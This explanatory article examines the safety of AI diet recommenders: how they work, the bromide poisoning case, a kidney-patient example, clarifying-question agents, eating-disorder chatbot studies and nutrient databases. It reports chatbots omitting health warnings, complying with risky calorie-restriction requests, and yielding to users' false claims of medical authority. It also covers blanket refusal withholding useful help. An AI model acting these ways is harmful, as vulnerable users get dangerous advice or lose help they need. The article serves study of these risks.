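# Safety of AI diet recommenders: explanations, clinical guidelines and data sources

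## How AI diet recommenders work and how they can cause harm

An AI diet recommender is software that uses AI to suggest foods, meals, diets or ingredient changes to a person. This includes recipe apps that learn what their users like, planning tools that fit meals to a patient's dietary limits, and general chatbots such as ChatGPT when someone asks them what to eat. For most users, a bad suggestion leads at worst to an unappealing meal, but it can injure people with diabetes, kidney disease, a food allergy or an eating disorder. The same software often serves both groups.

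A fifth of US adults use AI chatbots for diet and fitness information, according to a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026). The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics' *New Survey Signals National Nutrition Crisis as Misinformation Outpaces Evidence-Based Care* (2026) reports a higher figure, with one in three of 1,000 adults having used ChatGPT or another AI tool to generate a nutrition or weight-loss plan. These figures are hard to reconcile, since generating a plan is a narrower use than looking for information and should be less common. Pew's figure is probably more reliable, because the Academy represents dietitians and released its survey to launch a campaign for the profession.

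Questions about health in general are even more common. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that 32% of US adults asked a chatbot about health in the past year. According to OpenAI's own count, cited in Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026), more than 230 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health or wellness each week. Even a US government nutrition website has sent its visitors to Elon Musk's chatbot, Grok.

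### The kinds of system

Preference-based recommenders work like those on film or shopping sites. They record which recipes people open, save and rate, and offer each user what similar users liked. *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Elsweiler and colleagues found regular biases in what people choose on the recipe site Allrecipes, and used those biases to nudge users toward healthier recipes with little loss of accuracy. "Healthier" meant a better score on a UK Food Standards Agency scale that is the same for everyone, and a user's click history doesn't include blood test results.

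Rule-based planners use conditions that nutrition experts write by hand. For example, a rule might send specific advice to anyone whose cholesterol and saturated fat intake are both above set values. The Food4Me algorithm, which came out of a large study of personalised nutrition, applies such rules to a person's diet, body measurements, blood values and genes. The same inputs give the same advice, and anyone who has the rules can trace it. However, somebody must write a rule for every situation, and the system is of little use in cases that nobody foresaw.

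Optimising planners treat a menu as an arithmetic problem. Let xᵢ be the grams of food i in a day's meals, and aᵢⱼ the amount of nutrient j in each gram of that food. The program searches for the amounts that minimise some total, such as the cost or the distance from the person's usual diet, while every nutrient stays between a lower and an upper limit:

Lⱼ ≤ Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ ≤ Uⱼ

In 1945, the economist George Stigler posed a version of this problem as a search for the cheapest adequate diet. For a problem of this simple form, a solver either finds a menu within all the limits or shows that none exists. It will do the same even if a limit is wrong for the person or a nutrient figure is incorrect.

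Other systems use a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as "lentils, contain, potassium". Haussmann and colleagues built one called FoodKG, which Zhang and colleagues also cover. It connects about a million recipes to nutrient data from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and to health guidelines. A program can query it for recipes that contain no peanuts and have less than a given amount of sodium. If the stored facts are right, every recipe it returns meets both conditions. Chen and colleagues then added limits from the American Diabetes Association's guidelines, so a query from a user with diabetes automatically includes those limits.

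General chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and write answers to free-text questions. An LLM essentially predicts the most probable sequence of words, according to *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2026), an explainer for doctors in the *Cleveland Clinic Journal of Medicine*. Unless a developer has connected the model to a nutrient table, it predicts any sodium figure in its reply the same way it predicts the other words.

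In a study described in *Generative AI in Precision Nutrition* (Abdur Rahman, Dedousis and colleagues, 2026), Agne and Gedrich gave an older version of ChatGPT the diet and body data, blood values and genetic variants of 20 participants with obesity, then compared its replies with Food4Me's official feedback. ChatGPT's explanations were clear and sometimes agreed with Food4Me's algorithm. But it handled numbers badly, could not link nutrient intakes to particular foods, and gave only partly the same advice when the researchers repeated the question. Newer models are far better with numbers but still have no fixed set of rules that an outsider could read.

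Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the usual remedy. The system first looks up passages or records, and the language model then answers from them. Abdur Rahman and colleagues compare this to a student with an open book. Many chatbots now search the web before they reply, which makes them retrieval systems of a sort. It is unclear how much retrieval improves safety. Zhang and colleagues, writing about models that draw on knowledge graphs, call the approach a proposed mitigation and point out that studies have mostly measured whether the output meets its constraints, not whether fewer people are harmed.

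### From the question to the answer

All AI diet recommenders collect facts about the user, get nutrient figures for foods, apply a guideline about what the user should eat, and choose a food or a substitute. Good ones also explain the choice. Preference-based recommenders skip most of the guideline step, which is the main reason not to use them with patients.

A recipe generator by Gavai and van Hillegersberg, also covered in Abdur Rahman and colleagues' review, divides the work among separate data sources and components. It writes smoothie recipes for people with obesity or type 2 diabetes, so the user information it relies on is the diagnosis. Nutrient figures come from a food composition database, which lists the energy and nutrients in each food. The system also retrieves national dietary guidelines, lists of seasonal produce and a set of diabetes-friendly recipes. A language model writes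 the recipe, and a checking component, the "virtual nutritionist", adjusts it toward set thresholds for calories, fibre, fats and effect on blood sugar. Across 1,000 recipes, adherence to nutritional guidelines was 80.1%. Recipes tended to miss the fibre threshold, and very sweet fruit caused other failures. This result is fairly disappointing, given that the system had the relevant documents and a checker and only had to write smoothie recipes.

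Still, because the jobs were handled separately, the developers could find out where the failures came from. A plain chatbot does everything in one run of text prediction, so developers have no table or rule to inspect afterwards.

Errors in early steps also affect later ones. Aydin and colleagues used a language model only to turn typed requests into filters for the USDA database. Abdur Rahman and colleagues report that it extracted the constraints correctly for 91% of 30 simulated requests, and did worse on vague ones such as "light dinner with protein". When the filter is wrong, exact data in the database do not correct the mistake.

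### The bromide case

The best-known injury connected with AI diet advice is a poisoning reported in a medical journal on 5 August 2025. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He at first said he took no medicines or supplements, and his physical examination was normal.

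His chloride reading was 126 mmol/L, above the normal range of 98 to 108, while his sodium was normal at 141. Doctors check such readings with the anion gap (sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate), which is normally a small positive number. His was 141 − 126 − 36 = −21. A gap that far below zero suggests a false chloride reading, and bromide, which is chemically similar to chloride, registers as chloride on the common laboratory test. The doctors ruled out salicylate (the aspirin compound) and abnormal blood fats, consulted poison control, and settled on bromism, which is bromide poisoning. His bromide level turned out to be 1,700 mg/L, about 230 times the upper limit of the reference range (0.9 to 7.3).

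During his first day in hospital he grew more paranoid, heard and saw things that were not there, and tried to escape. Doctors placed him on an involuntary psychiatric hold and gave him fluids, electrolytes and an antipsychotic. He stayed for three weeks, and two weeks after his discharge he was stable without the antipsychotic.

Once he had improved, he could explain what he had done. He had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and noticed that everything he found was about eating less sodium. He had studied nutrition at college and decided to experiment on himself by eliminating chloride instead. He read on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride, then bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months.

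The doctors never saw the patient's chat log, so only he knows what ChatGPT told him. They infer from the dates that he used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they suspect that the swap came up for another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, the reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it contained no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Retellings have left out this uncertainty. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* (2026) reports that the chatbot suggested he swap his salt for sodium bromide, which nobody has established.

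Other things had also gone wrong besides ChatGPT. The man had chosen his strange goal before he asked it for advice. He distilled his own water and kept to an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet, and the doctors found him deficient in vitamin C, vitamin B12 and folate. This single case shows that such a poisoning can happen, but it cannot be used to estimate how often. When Live Science asked about the case for *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, OpenAI pointed to its terms, under which users should not treat the output as a substitute for professional advice.

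Current chatbots seem to no longer make this mistake. Illingworth (2026), in *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, put the man's question to four of them in October 2026, and none repeated it, but he worried about what their answers left out. This was one writer's informal test, but the pattern is plausible because a notorious error is easy to spot and correct, whereas a missing warning matters only to the few users it concerns, who are the least likely to know that it is missing.

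### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a recommendation is safe tend to run three questions together, and the bromide case pulls them apart.

In this case, no one can inspect the reasons for the model's reply. The log is unavailable, and even a complete log would contain only the wording of the reply, not the text from which the model learned to connect chloride with bromide.

Advice to eat less salt is about sodium, chiefly because sodium raises blood pressure. The body needs chloride, and no standard dietary guideline tells healthy adults to eliminate it. The man assumed that the lack of such advice in the literature was an oversight. A dietitian, who is qualified to treat disease through diet, would have questioned his goal before discussing any replacement for chloride.

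Bromide can replace chloride in some household uses of chemicals, but making this substitution in food is dangerous. ChatGPT 3.5's reply to the doctors did not distinguish between these uses.

A system can do well on any two of explanations, clinical guidelines and data sources and still fail. A planner might list every rule and source it used, with correct nutrient figures, but apply the general public's diet advice to a man with failing kidneys. Another might use the correct kidney guideline and explain each step, but take its potassium figure from the wrong entry in the food table. A chatbot's suggestion might happen to fit the right guideline and use accurate data, but without an explanation nobody can tell it from a lucky guess.

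### Who has something to lose

Most healthy adults can tolerate a badly balanced week of eating, and their kidneys clear surplus sodium or potassium. Bad dietary advice is more dangerous when the body can no longer correct for it, when a drug interferes with that correction, or when even a trace of the wrong food is harmful. Abdur Rahman and colleagues review a study in which dietitians judged GPT-4's explanations of food products and found errors, including a product wrongly described as gluten-free. That mistake would not matter to most shoppers, but it could lead someone with coeliac disease to eat gluten, which injures their gut. *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reports that chatbot advice could also make eating disorders worse.

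Average accuracy is a poor guide to the safety of AI diet recommenders. Suppose a tool gives acceptable advice to 95 users in 100. It does little harm if the other five are a random draw but is dangerous if they are the five with kidney disease or an allergy, and its score is 95% in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a professional needs to review a language model's output when a user has several diseases, a therapeutic limit on some nutrient, a food allergy, or cultural dietary needs.

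Many people never see a nutrition professional. In the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics survey, 86% of the public had never consulted one. High costs and heavy workloads often limit access, according to PsyPost's *Popular AI chatbots generate unsafe diet plans for teenagers*, and in KFF's poll, a fifth of the people who ask AI about health gave cost or access as a major reason. Doctors can also lack practical suggestions. Oman Observer's *Should you take nutrition advice from a chatbot?* (2026) describes Julie Bernstein, a 76-year-old vegan whose physician wanted her to eat more protein. He or she could not think how Bernstein might do so without meat and suggested that she try ChatGPT. Within moments she had menus, grocery lists and preparation instructions built around lentils, quinoa and chia seeds, and she was delighted.

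For many users, a chatbot should be compared with their own searching and with influencers, whose nutrition tips 46% of Americans in the Academy's survey had acted on. A decent chatbot may well be an improvement on these. Zhang and colleagues also cite a trial with 368 participants in which a fully automated diabetes prevention programme matched human coaches, with 31.7% of its users reaching the combined goal against 31.9% of those with a coach. More people started the automated programme, 93.4% against 82.7%. But preventing diabetes mostly means steady, ordinary changes in eating and exercise, so the trial is weak evidence about patients for whom a single nutrient can be a hazard.

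### A man and his soup

An invented patient of that kind is a 68-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and is not very active. He has high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease (CKD), a lasting loss of kidney function. Doctors stage CKD by the eGFR, an estimate of how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres per minute for a standard body size. His eGFR is 38, which is in stage 3b (30 to 44); a healthy young adult's is about 100. He takes an ACE inhibitor, a blood-pressure drug that can also raise potassium by reducing how much the kidneys remove. His blood potassium is 5.1 mmol/L, just above the upper limit of about 5.0 that many laboratories use. A much higher level can disturb the heart's rhythm.

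He asks an AI diet recommender for a lower-salt version of a lentil soup he likes. The recipe calls for 5 g of salt, which is about 39% sodium by weight, so the pot contains close to 2 g of sodium. Unlike the man who gave up chloride, he has a sensible goal that his doctor would encourage.

If his healthy neighbour asked for a soup with less salt, almost any suggestion would be suitable, such as halving the salt, adding lemon and cumin, using more tomatoes or buying a salt substitute. Some of these are unsuitable for him because many salt substitutes contain potassium chloride, and the tomatoes and lentils add more potassium. His request mentions only the soup and the wish for less salt, so it is identical to the one his neighbour would have typed.

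## What the system must know about the person before it recommends a food

A diet recommender needs facts about the person as well as the request. If it used only the request, it would have to recommend the same soup to a person with kidney disease and a healthy person who asked for the same thing.

A person's diagnoses, medicines, allergies and laboratory values can each reverse a recommendation. Laboratory values are needed as well as the diagnosis because they show how well the body is coping at present. Pregnancy makes raw fish and alcohol unsafe. Age changes how much a person needs to eat, and *AI-Generated Meal Plans For Dieting Teens Could Be Harmful, Study Warns* (Thompson, 2026) describes AI meal plans for dieting teenagers that had too few calories for healthy growth. Calorie figures and food rules can harm someone with an eating disorder, whichever food they concern.

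In the man's case, the safe answer changes as the system learns one fact after another:

| Latest fact learned | Salt substitute with potassium chloride | Lentils and tomatoes |
|---|---|---|
| His request only | Acceptable for most people | Fine |
| High blood pressure | Looks like a good idea | Fine |
| CKD, stage 3b | Unsafe unless his doctor agrees | Depends on his blood potassium |
| ACE inhibitor | Unsafe, since the drug also raises potassium | Depends on his blood potassium |
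| Blood potassium of 5.1 mmol/L | Ruled out | Portion needs working out |

Replacing sodium with potassium tends to lower blood pressure, so a system that has only the second row's diagnosis on record has more reason to suggest the substitute than one with no information at all. The diagnosis is accurate and relevant, but relying on it alone makes the advice worse. Halving the salt and adding lemon and cumin is acceptable in every row.

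### Choosing which question to ask

Language models often don't detect that a fact about the person is missing, and reply with generic advice or a list of possibilities and caveats. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that asks the user for missing facts before the chatbot answers. A knowledge graph links foods to the conditions in which they are risky, and a rule-based controller makes every decision. A language model (GPT-5.5) only interprets the query, words the questions and formats the results. The same answers therefore always lead to the same questions, and a reviewer can trace why the program asked each one.

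One of their examples is a person with type 2 diabetes who asks whether they can eat white rice with chicken curry, and leaves out the diabetes. The program works through the query as follows:

1. The language model picks out the food terms, and the controller matches them to entries in the graph. It drops any term it cannot match.
2. The controller retrieves up to 50 conditions for which the graph marks those foods as risky, and gives each the same weight.
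3. It selects the yes/no question that should narrow the list most. This can concern one condition or a whole family of them.
4. The language model puts the question into plain words, and the user answers.
5. The controller deletes every condition that conflicts with the answer, then returns to step 3. It stops once the user confirms a risky condition or denies them all, or when no further question would help.
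6. The chatbot receives the original query, the answers and the evidence from the graph, usually with a suggested verdict, and decides whether the food is okay.

Step 3 uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If b(h) is the weight of condition h, the entropy is

H = −Σ b(h) log₂ b(h)

With eight equally weighted conditions, the entropy H is 3 bits. A question about a family that contains four of them leaves four whatever the user answers, which reduces H to 2 bits, so the gain is 1 bit. A question about a single condition has a one in eight chance of identifying the condition and otherwise leaves seven, so the expected gain is about 0.54 bits. The program therefore tends to ask broad questions first.

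The formula has no term for harm, so it gives a condition that could make the food fatal the same weight as heartburn. The order of the questions hardly matters if the user answers them all, but it matters a great deal if they stop after two.

Step 5 is a more serious problem for the man with the soup, because a "yes" to a family question deletes every condition outside that family. If the program first asks whether he has a heart or blood-pressure condition, and kidney disease is in another family in the graph, his truthful "yes" removes kidney disease from the list and the program never asks about it. Abbasian and colleagues acknowledge that patients with several diseases need a version that can keep more than one possibility open. The food version also asks only about conditions, so it would not find out about his ACE inhibitor or his potassium level.

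### Results against models that answer at once

The food-safety test had 487 questions covering 38 health contexts. The researchers removed the phrase that gave the person's condition, and a simulated user held on to it and answered the program's questions, always correctly. The right verdict was "okay" for 301 questions and "not okay" for 186. Five models gave verdicts, once with the program's help and once directly:

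| Model | Accuracy, direct | Accuracy, with questions | Unsafe foods missed, direct | Unsafe foods missed, with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.3% | 89.3% | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.3% | 91.8% | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 90.3% | 5 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.8% | 86.9% | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 85.0% | 86.4% | 9 | 9 |

In this comparison, the models that answered directly received the full question, including the person's condition. Nobody tested them on the shortened version, which is what real users type. A model that replied "okay" to every shortened question would be right 62% of the time and miss all 186 unsafe foods.

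So the test doesn't measure how much harm comes from answering too soon, but it does show that a program that starts without knowing the condition can learn it by asking, and end up slightly more accurate than models that were given it at the start. Something other than the questions must account for the extra accuracy. The program also passed on evidence from the graph, and its final prompt contained rules for judging foods, whereas the direct prompt asked for a one-word verdict and no explanation. The researchers also used a food-safety graph to decide the correct answers, and that graph draws on the same sources as the program's own, so some of the program's accuracy probably just reflects the shared sources.

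With the program, the average share of unsafe foods missed fell from 9.2% to 6.8%, but all of that improvement came from Claude Opus 4.8. The other four models together missed 57 unsafe foods with the program and 44 without it. Most of that increase came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which became less likely to forbid safe foods but more likely to allow unsafe ones, a change that is worse overall for a kidney patient.

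A second test, on diagnosis, was a fairer comparison because every setup began with the same information, about half of each synthetic patient's symptoms. Models that answered directly ranked the exact diagnosis first in at most 11.0% of 1,034 cases, compared with 57.7% to 71.1% when the system asked questions first. Clearly, asking questions recovers missing facts when the user knows them and reports them correctly.

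Early kidney disease usually causes no symptoms, and many people who have it have never had the blood test that would reveal it. If the program asked whether they had kidney disease, they would answer "no" in good faith, and it would stop considering the disease for the rest of the conversation.

### Eating disorders

A person with an eating disorder may not regard it as an illness, and may present extreme restriction as an ordinary goal. In that case, asking directly is of little use, and harmful advice can look normal. In 2023 the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) shut down its chatbot, Tessa, after a user named Maxwell raised concerns about it on social media. Michigan Public (2023) quoted the explanation that Tessa's tips might sound benign to most people, but that a focus on weight loss fuels an eating disorder. NEDA had meant Tessa to give only prewritten replies. *From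 Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) recounts NEDA's statement that the technology provider switched to a generative model without NEDA's knowledge.

Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Food Noise & False Safety*, tested how much a model's reply depends on what the user discloses. Each of their 11,712 prompts combined a statement about the user with a request. Some statements gave a neutral goal, such as eating well or losing weight. Others disclosed anorexia, bulimia, binge eating disorder or orthorexia (an obsession with eating healthily). A third group imitated attempts to get around safeguards, with the user claiming to be a specialist doctor, to have been sent to the chatbot by a doctor, or to be asking for a friend.

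The requests were for information or permission. Information requests were for a food suggestion or a one-day meal plan, sometimes with a limit of 2,000 or 1,000 calories. Permission requests took the form "Can I eat...?" or "Am I allowed to eat...?" and were about broccoli, butter, a mother's cake, or non-food items such as chalk. Clinicians treat permission requests as a warning sign, since seeking reassurance about food can keep the disorder going.

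The researchers ran the prompts on three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, which are well behind current ones. None refused consistently. When the statement was neutral but the request was risky, such as the 1,000-calorie plan, Qwen always complied and the others usually did. When the request was ordinary but the statement disclosed a disorder or used one of the workarounds, Gemma refused outright 94% of the time and the other two about 46%. A claim of professional authority made Qwen much more compliant but had no such effect on Gemma.

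A clinician who specialises in eating disorders and co-wrote the paper rated 268 of the replies. By the paper's own counts, 153 of these (57%) were safe, made up of all 60 full refusals and 93 of the 208 replies that gave advice. The paper reports 44.7% as the share of all 268 judged safe, but that figure covers only the replies that gave advice. The sample also differs from the full set, because Qwen refused nothing in it but refused many of the risky prompts overall. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often chatbots in general give unsafe advice.

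Refusals received a perfect score because the clinician was judging whether a reply contained guidance that could feed the disorder, and a refusal contains none. The score does not measure what the person does next, so it does not by itself justify refusing. The experts whom Pucci and colleagues consulted warned that pointing people to official resources may not work, especially for isolated users who want validation. They suggested that a chatbot could instead ask a reflective question such as "Are you sure you want to know this?"

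Of Qwen's 23 answers to ordinary requests from users who disclosed nothing, 22 were safe. Gemma gave seven direct answers when both the user's statement and the request were risky, and the clinician judged all of them safe. Some cautious-sounding replies failed because they first advised the user to see a specialist and then supplied the meal plan anyway.

The study counted phrases that may encourage a preoccupation with food, and its list of restrictive phrases includes "limit sodium". The man with the soup needs that advice, but it can be a hazard for someone else, so diet software cannot filter phrases safely without facts about the user.

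### Newer models and real questions

Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, ran a similar test in November 2026 with newer open models, Gemma 4 (31B), GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.6 (27B). They took 97 questions from an online forum for people with eating disorders. In a typical question, someone close to their "ultimate goal weight", a term from these communities, asks how to lose 20 pounds in a month. Each model answered every question first without a user profile and then with 16 short profiles that varied gender, race and body mass index (BMI, weight relative to height). About 70% of the profiles also mentioned an eating disorder. Anthropic's Claude graded the replies on seven kinds of harm, and a clinician checked a sample. They agreed on 74% of the ratings. Claude was usually more lenient when they differed, so the replies were probably somewhat worse than the scores suggest.

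High-risk replies were about twice as common when the question came without a profile, even though the questions contained many cues. Mentioning an eating disorder in the profile raised the safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. The newer models almost never refused (0.04% of replies), so refusals don't explain the difference.

BMI made a larger difference than race or gender. Replies to low-BMI users scored about 15 points higher than replies to high-BMI users with Gemma and GLM, and 25 points higher with Qwen. The gaps for race and gender were generally under five points, in favour of white users and women. Some extra caution is right when an underweight person wants to lose weight, but people of any size can have an eating disorder, and a high-BMI user who gives their weight honestly may get less protection because of it.

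Wang and colleagues argue against blanket refusal because it treats ordinary questions about food as symptoms and withholds useful help. There is some evidence that chatbots can help this group. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues that included adults at elevated risk of eating disorders. Chatbot users improved more than people on a waiting list. However, a waiting list is a weak comparison, and the chatbot was tested as a mental-health treatment, not as a meal planner.

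Instead of asking, a system can check every message for warning signs. *Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes WellnessBot, an experimental chatbot for people with eating disorders that does this and looks up supportive strategies when it finds any. Checking messages seems better suited to eating disorders than a questionnaire, since it doesn't depend on the user naming the problem. It may also be the only protection for children who hide what they are doing. Eating Recovery Center's *Parents may not know* (September 2026) warned of children using chatbots as a "secret eating disorder coach". The centre sells treatment, so it has a financial interest in the subject, but secrecy is a well-known feature of these illnesses.

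### When to ask and when to stop

People may not be willing to answer so many questions. Abbasian and colleagues' program asked an average of six questions about a single food, and in one case eleven. They did not test whether patients would tolerate that, and someone who wants a soup recipe can use a chatbot that asks nothing. The questions also cover pregnancy, kidney disease and mental illness, which many people would rather not disclose to a recipe app.

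Abbasian and colleagues suggest looking facts up in medical records or connected devices, and asking only when no source has the answer. This would spare the man a few intrusive questions and find his potassium level, which he may well not remember. But it would also give the program access to much more data than it needs to recommend a soup. The program should at least respect the patient's preferences about which sources it may consult, as they propose.

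To limit the burden on the person, the system should ask a question only when the answer could change its advice. Less salt with lemon and cumin suits nearly everyone, so the system can suggest it straight away. Before suggesting potassium chloride as a salt substitute, it should ask one question that would cover most of the danger: "Do you have kidney disease, or take medicine for your heart or blood pressure?" If the person says yes or doesn't answer, the system should leave the substitute out and explain why. The person loses very little by going without it, whereas a wrong guess could affect their heart.

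This is abstention, an explicit refusal to answer without a defensible basis, applied to one ingredient rather than the whole conversation. Abbasian and colleagues' program could abstain in the diagnosis test, and did so in 35 cases. It could not abstain in the food test, where a model had to choose "okay" or "not okay" for all 487 questions, including two for which the graph had returned no risky condition to ask about.

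When a user shows signs of an eating disorder, the system should usually withhold the calorie target or the list of permitted foods but continue the conversation. In the man's case, before recommending the lentils and tomatoes, the system needs his latest blood potassium, which he cannot supply from memory, and the amount of potassium in a bowl of his soup, which he has probably never seen.

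## Where nutrient figures come from and how to check them

A diet recommender has to estimate the potassium in the man's soup from a food composition database, because people don't send their dinner to a laboratory. His recipe uses 200 g of dried lentils and 400 g of fresh tomatoes and makes four bowls. To estimate the potassium in one bowl, the recommender multiplies the weight of each ingredient by its potassium per gram, adds the results and divides by four. Finding the right potassium figure for each ingredient is harder than doing this arithmetic.

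### How a food composition database is built

Compilers have four ways to fill such a database. They can have a laboratory analyse samples of a food, which is the most direct and most expensive way. They can copy figures from product labels. They can calculate a dish's figures from its ingredients, allowing for the water and vitamins that cooking removes. Or they can take figures from another table or a published paper.

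Food composition databases very commonly borrow their figures. *The state of food composition databases* (Brinkley, Gallo-Franco and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 101 databases covering 110 countries. Only 11 used just their own laboratory results, while 42 used only borrowed data and 44 used both. Borrowed figures may not match the local food, because variety, soil, climate and processing all change what a food contains. The databases that used only their own analyses averaged 488 foods, and the largest ones mostly borrow, so a long list of foods is not a sign of quality.

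Even a laboratory figure is an average of the samples tested, so the lentils in the man's cupboard may contain noticeably more or less potassium than the table lists.

### The main US sources

Many AI diet recommenders use FoodData Central, the website where USDA publishes its nutrient tables. Knowledge graphs built on USDA data, such as FoodKG, inherit any faults in it. FoodData Central contains several data sets that differ a lot. The counts below are for the releases that Liao and Li checked for their own food-matching service (*Nutrition Data Infrastructure for the AI Era*, 2026).

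| Data set | Foods | Where the figures come from | Main weakness for a patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation Foods | 365 | Recent laboratory analyses of basic foods | Covers very few foods |
| SR Legacy | 7,793 | USDA's older general table, a mix of analyses, calculations and borrowed values | USDA no longer updates it |
| FNDDS 2021–2023 | 5,432 | Calculations for the foods that people report in a national diet survey | Describes a typical version of each dish |
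| Branded Foods | Far more than the others | Manufacturers' labels | Holds little beyond what the label lists |

The Food and Nutrient Database for Dietary Studies (FNDDS) was designed to give survey staff a record for whatever people remember eating. It covers the same 65 nutrients for every food and lists portion weights, including one for people who don't remember how much they had. Its record for lentil soup would be a reasonable choice if the man had eaten the soup in a restaurant. For soup he makes himself, it is better to look up each ingredient, since his recipe may differ a lot from the typical one. FNDDS also lacks some foods that are common among particular groups. Brinkley and colleagues cite a study that found 97 foods commonly eaten in Hawaii, such as the taro dish poi, missing from the database.

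Branded food data are the hardest to maintain. *Leveraging large language models to maintain a branded food product database* (Hauff, Krems and Kohl, 2026) describes them as vast, fast-changing and uneven in quality. In that study, a fine-tuned language model beat individual human experts at sorting the product data, but models without fine-tuning did not do well enough. *FoodScribe* (Gouda, Sala-Climent and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that matches diet diaries to FoodData Central. The tool leaves out branded products because including them made its matches less accurate.

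### Gaps, label tolerances and old figures

A blank in a table usually means that nobody measured the nutrient, not that the food has none. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (Izzard, Eshkiki and Caraffini, 2026) cites an evaluation in which SR Legacy had gaps for all 40 essential nutrients and was about 70% complete in the average food group. If a program reads a blank as zero, the food looks ideal for anyone who has to limit that nutrient. An optimising planner makes this worse by repeatedly picking foods with blank potassium values to stay under a potassium limit.

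Branded products have the most missing nutrient figures. In the Slovenian database used in *Evaluation of LLMs in retrieving food and nutritional context for RAG systems* (Požarnik Vavken, Eftimov and colleagues, 2026), a branded product typically has about eight figures, while a generic food analysed in a laboratory can have up to 366. European labels don't have to list potassium, though US labels do. A search of European products for low-potassium soup will therefore exclude almost all soups or, if it counts missing figures as zero, return almost all of them.

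Estimating a missing nutrient figure from a food's other nutrients is often not accurate enough. *Nutrient Estimation from 24-Hour Food Recalls Using Machine Learning and Database Mapping* (2019) tried this for lactose, which researchers could find only in a database that requires a paid licence. The best predictive model explained about a third of the variation in lactose (R² of 0.33). Matching each food to the licensed database by both nutrients and name gave an R² of 0.76.

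The nutrient content of a food can also legally differ from its label. European guidance accepts a difference of 0.375 g of salt per 100 g in foods with less than 1.25 g, so a canned soup labelled 0.75 g per 100 g could contain 1.125 g. US rules let sodium exceed the label by up to 20%. For minerals that occur naturally in a food, such as potassium, they require at least 80% of the declared amount and accept a reasonable excess. This protects shoppers from getting too little potassium, but someone whose kidneys struggle to remove it needs protection from getting too much.

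Old entries are common. Of the databases that Brinkley and colleagues reviewed, 38 had never been updated, and another 11 had not been updated for at least a decade. Entries go out of date as analytical methods improve, growers switch varieties and manufacturers change their recipes. Recipe changes are the more serious problem for this man. A common way to cut the sodium in a canned soup is to replace some of the salt with potassium chloride. An entry from before the change would list too much sodium and too little potassium, and the potassium error could hurt him.

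Brinkley and colleagues report that estimates of nutrient intake from a single diet can differ by 20 to 45% depending on the database. This range comes from studies in the late 1990s and may not hold for today's tables, although people often quote it as if it were current. It is still a reason not to trust a daily total to the nearest milligram.

### FAIR data and correct data

Researchers often judge databases by the FAIR principles (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable), which Brinkley and colleagues turned into 13 yes-or-no criteria. A findable database has a permanent identifier or web address. The accessibility criteria cover public access, downloads, machine-readable files and a programming interface (API) through which other programs can request data. An interoperable database uses standard descriptions of food groups, scientific names, nutrients and methods of analysis.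 A reusable one has a licence, a record of where the data came from, and enough background to interpret the data.

All 101 databases were findable, but only 32% had an API and 49% had a statement of what users may do with the data. Only 17 met all 13 criteria, including FoodData Central, the UK's CoFID and France's Ciqual, and all 17 came from richer countries. A developer who wants to serve people elsewhere may have to work from a PDF or use US figures, which may not match the local food.

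None of the criteria covers whether the figures are correct, and Brinkley and colleagues did not check this. Izzard and colleagues note that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found entries in Spain's BEDCA, one of the 17, with more than 100 g of fatty acids per 100 g of food, which is impossible. FAIR data make errors like this easier to find, provided someone runs a program to scan the whole table for them.

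### Matching "lentil soup" to a record

If the man types "lentil soup", a program has to choose among records for home-made, canned, reduced-sodium and other versions. Liao and Li's Nutrition Data Service, which they described in August 2026, does it like this:

1. A language model (Gemini 3.6 Flash) splits the description into a base food and a fixed set of traits, such as cooked state, form, preservation and dish type. Here it might fill in lentils and soup and leave the other traits blank.
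2. A search by meaning retrieves up to 250 records. It represents each description as a list of numbers, so that similar foods lie close together, and scores each record as 0.70 × similarity + 0.30 × agreement on traits. Traits that the user left out do not count.
3. A search by words retrieves up to 25 records whose names share words with the query.
4. The program combines the two lists. A record earns 1/(60 + rank) for each list it appears in, and its score is the sum.
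5. A language model compares the top 25 records with the original description and returns up to five in order. If none is defensible, the service reports that it has no supported match.

If a home-made lentil soup comes third in the search by meaning and first in the search by words, its combined score is 1/63 + 1/61, or about 0.032. A lentil stew that comes first in the search by meaning but shares too few words to make the other list scores 1/61, or about 0.016. Adding 60 to each rank makes the difference between first and third place tiny, so appearing on both lists matters more than coming first on one. Even a record that comes 50th by meaning and 25th by words scores higher than the stew, at about 0.021.

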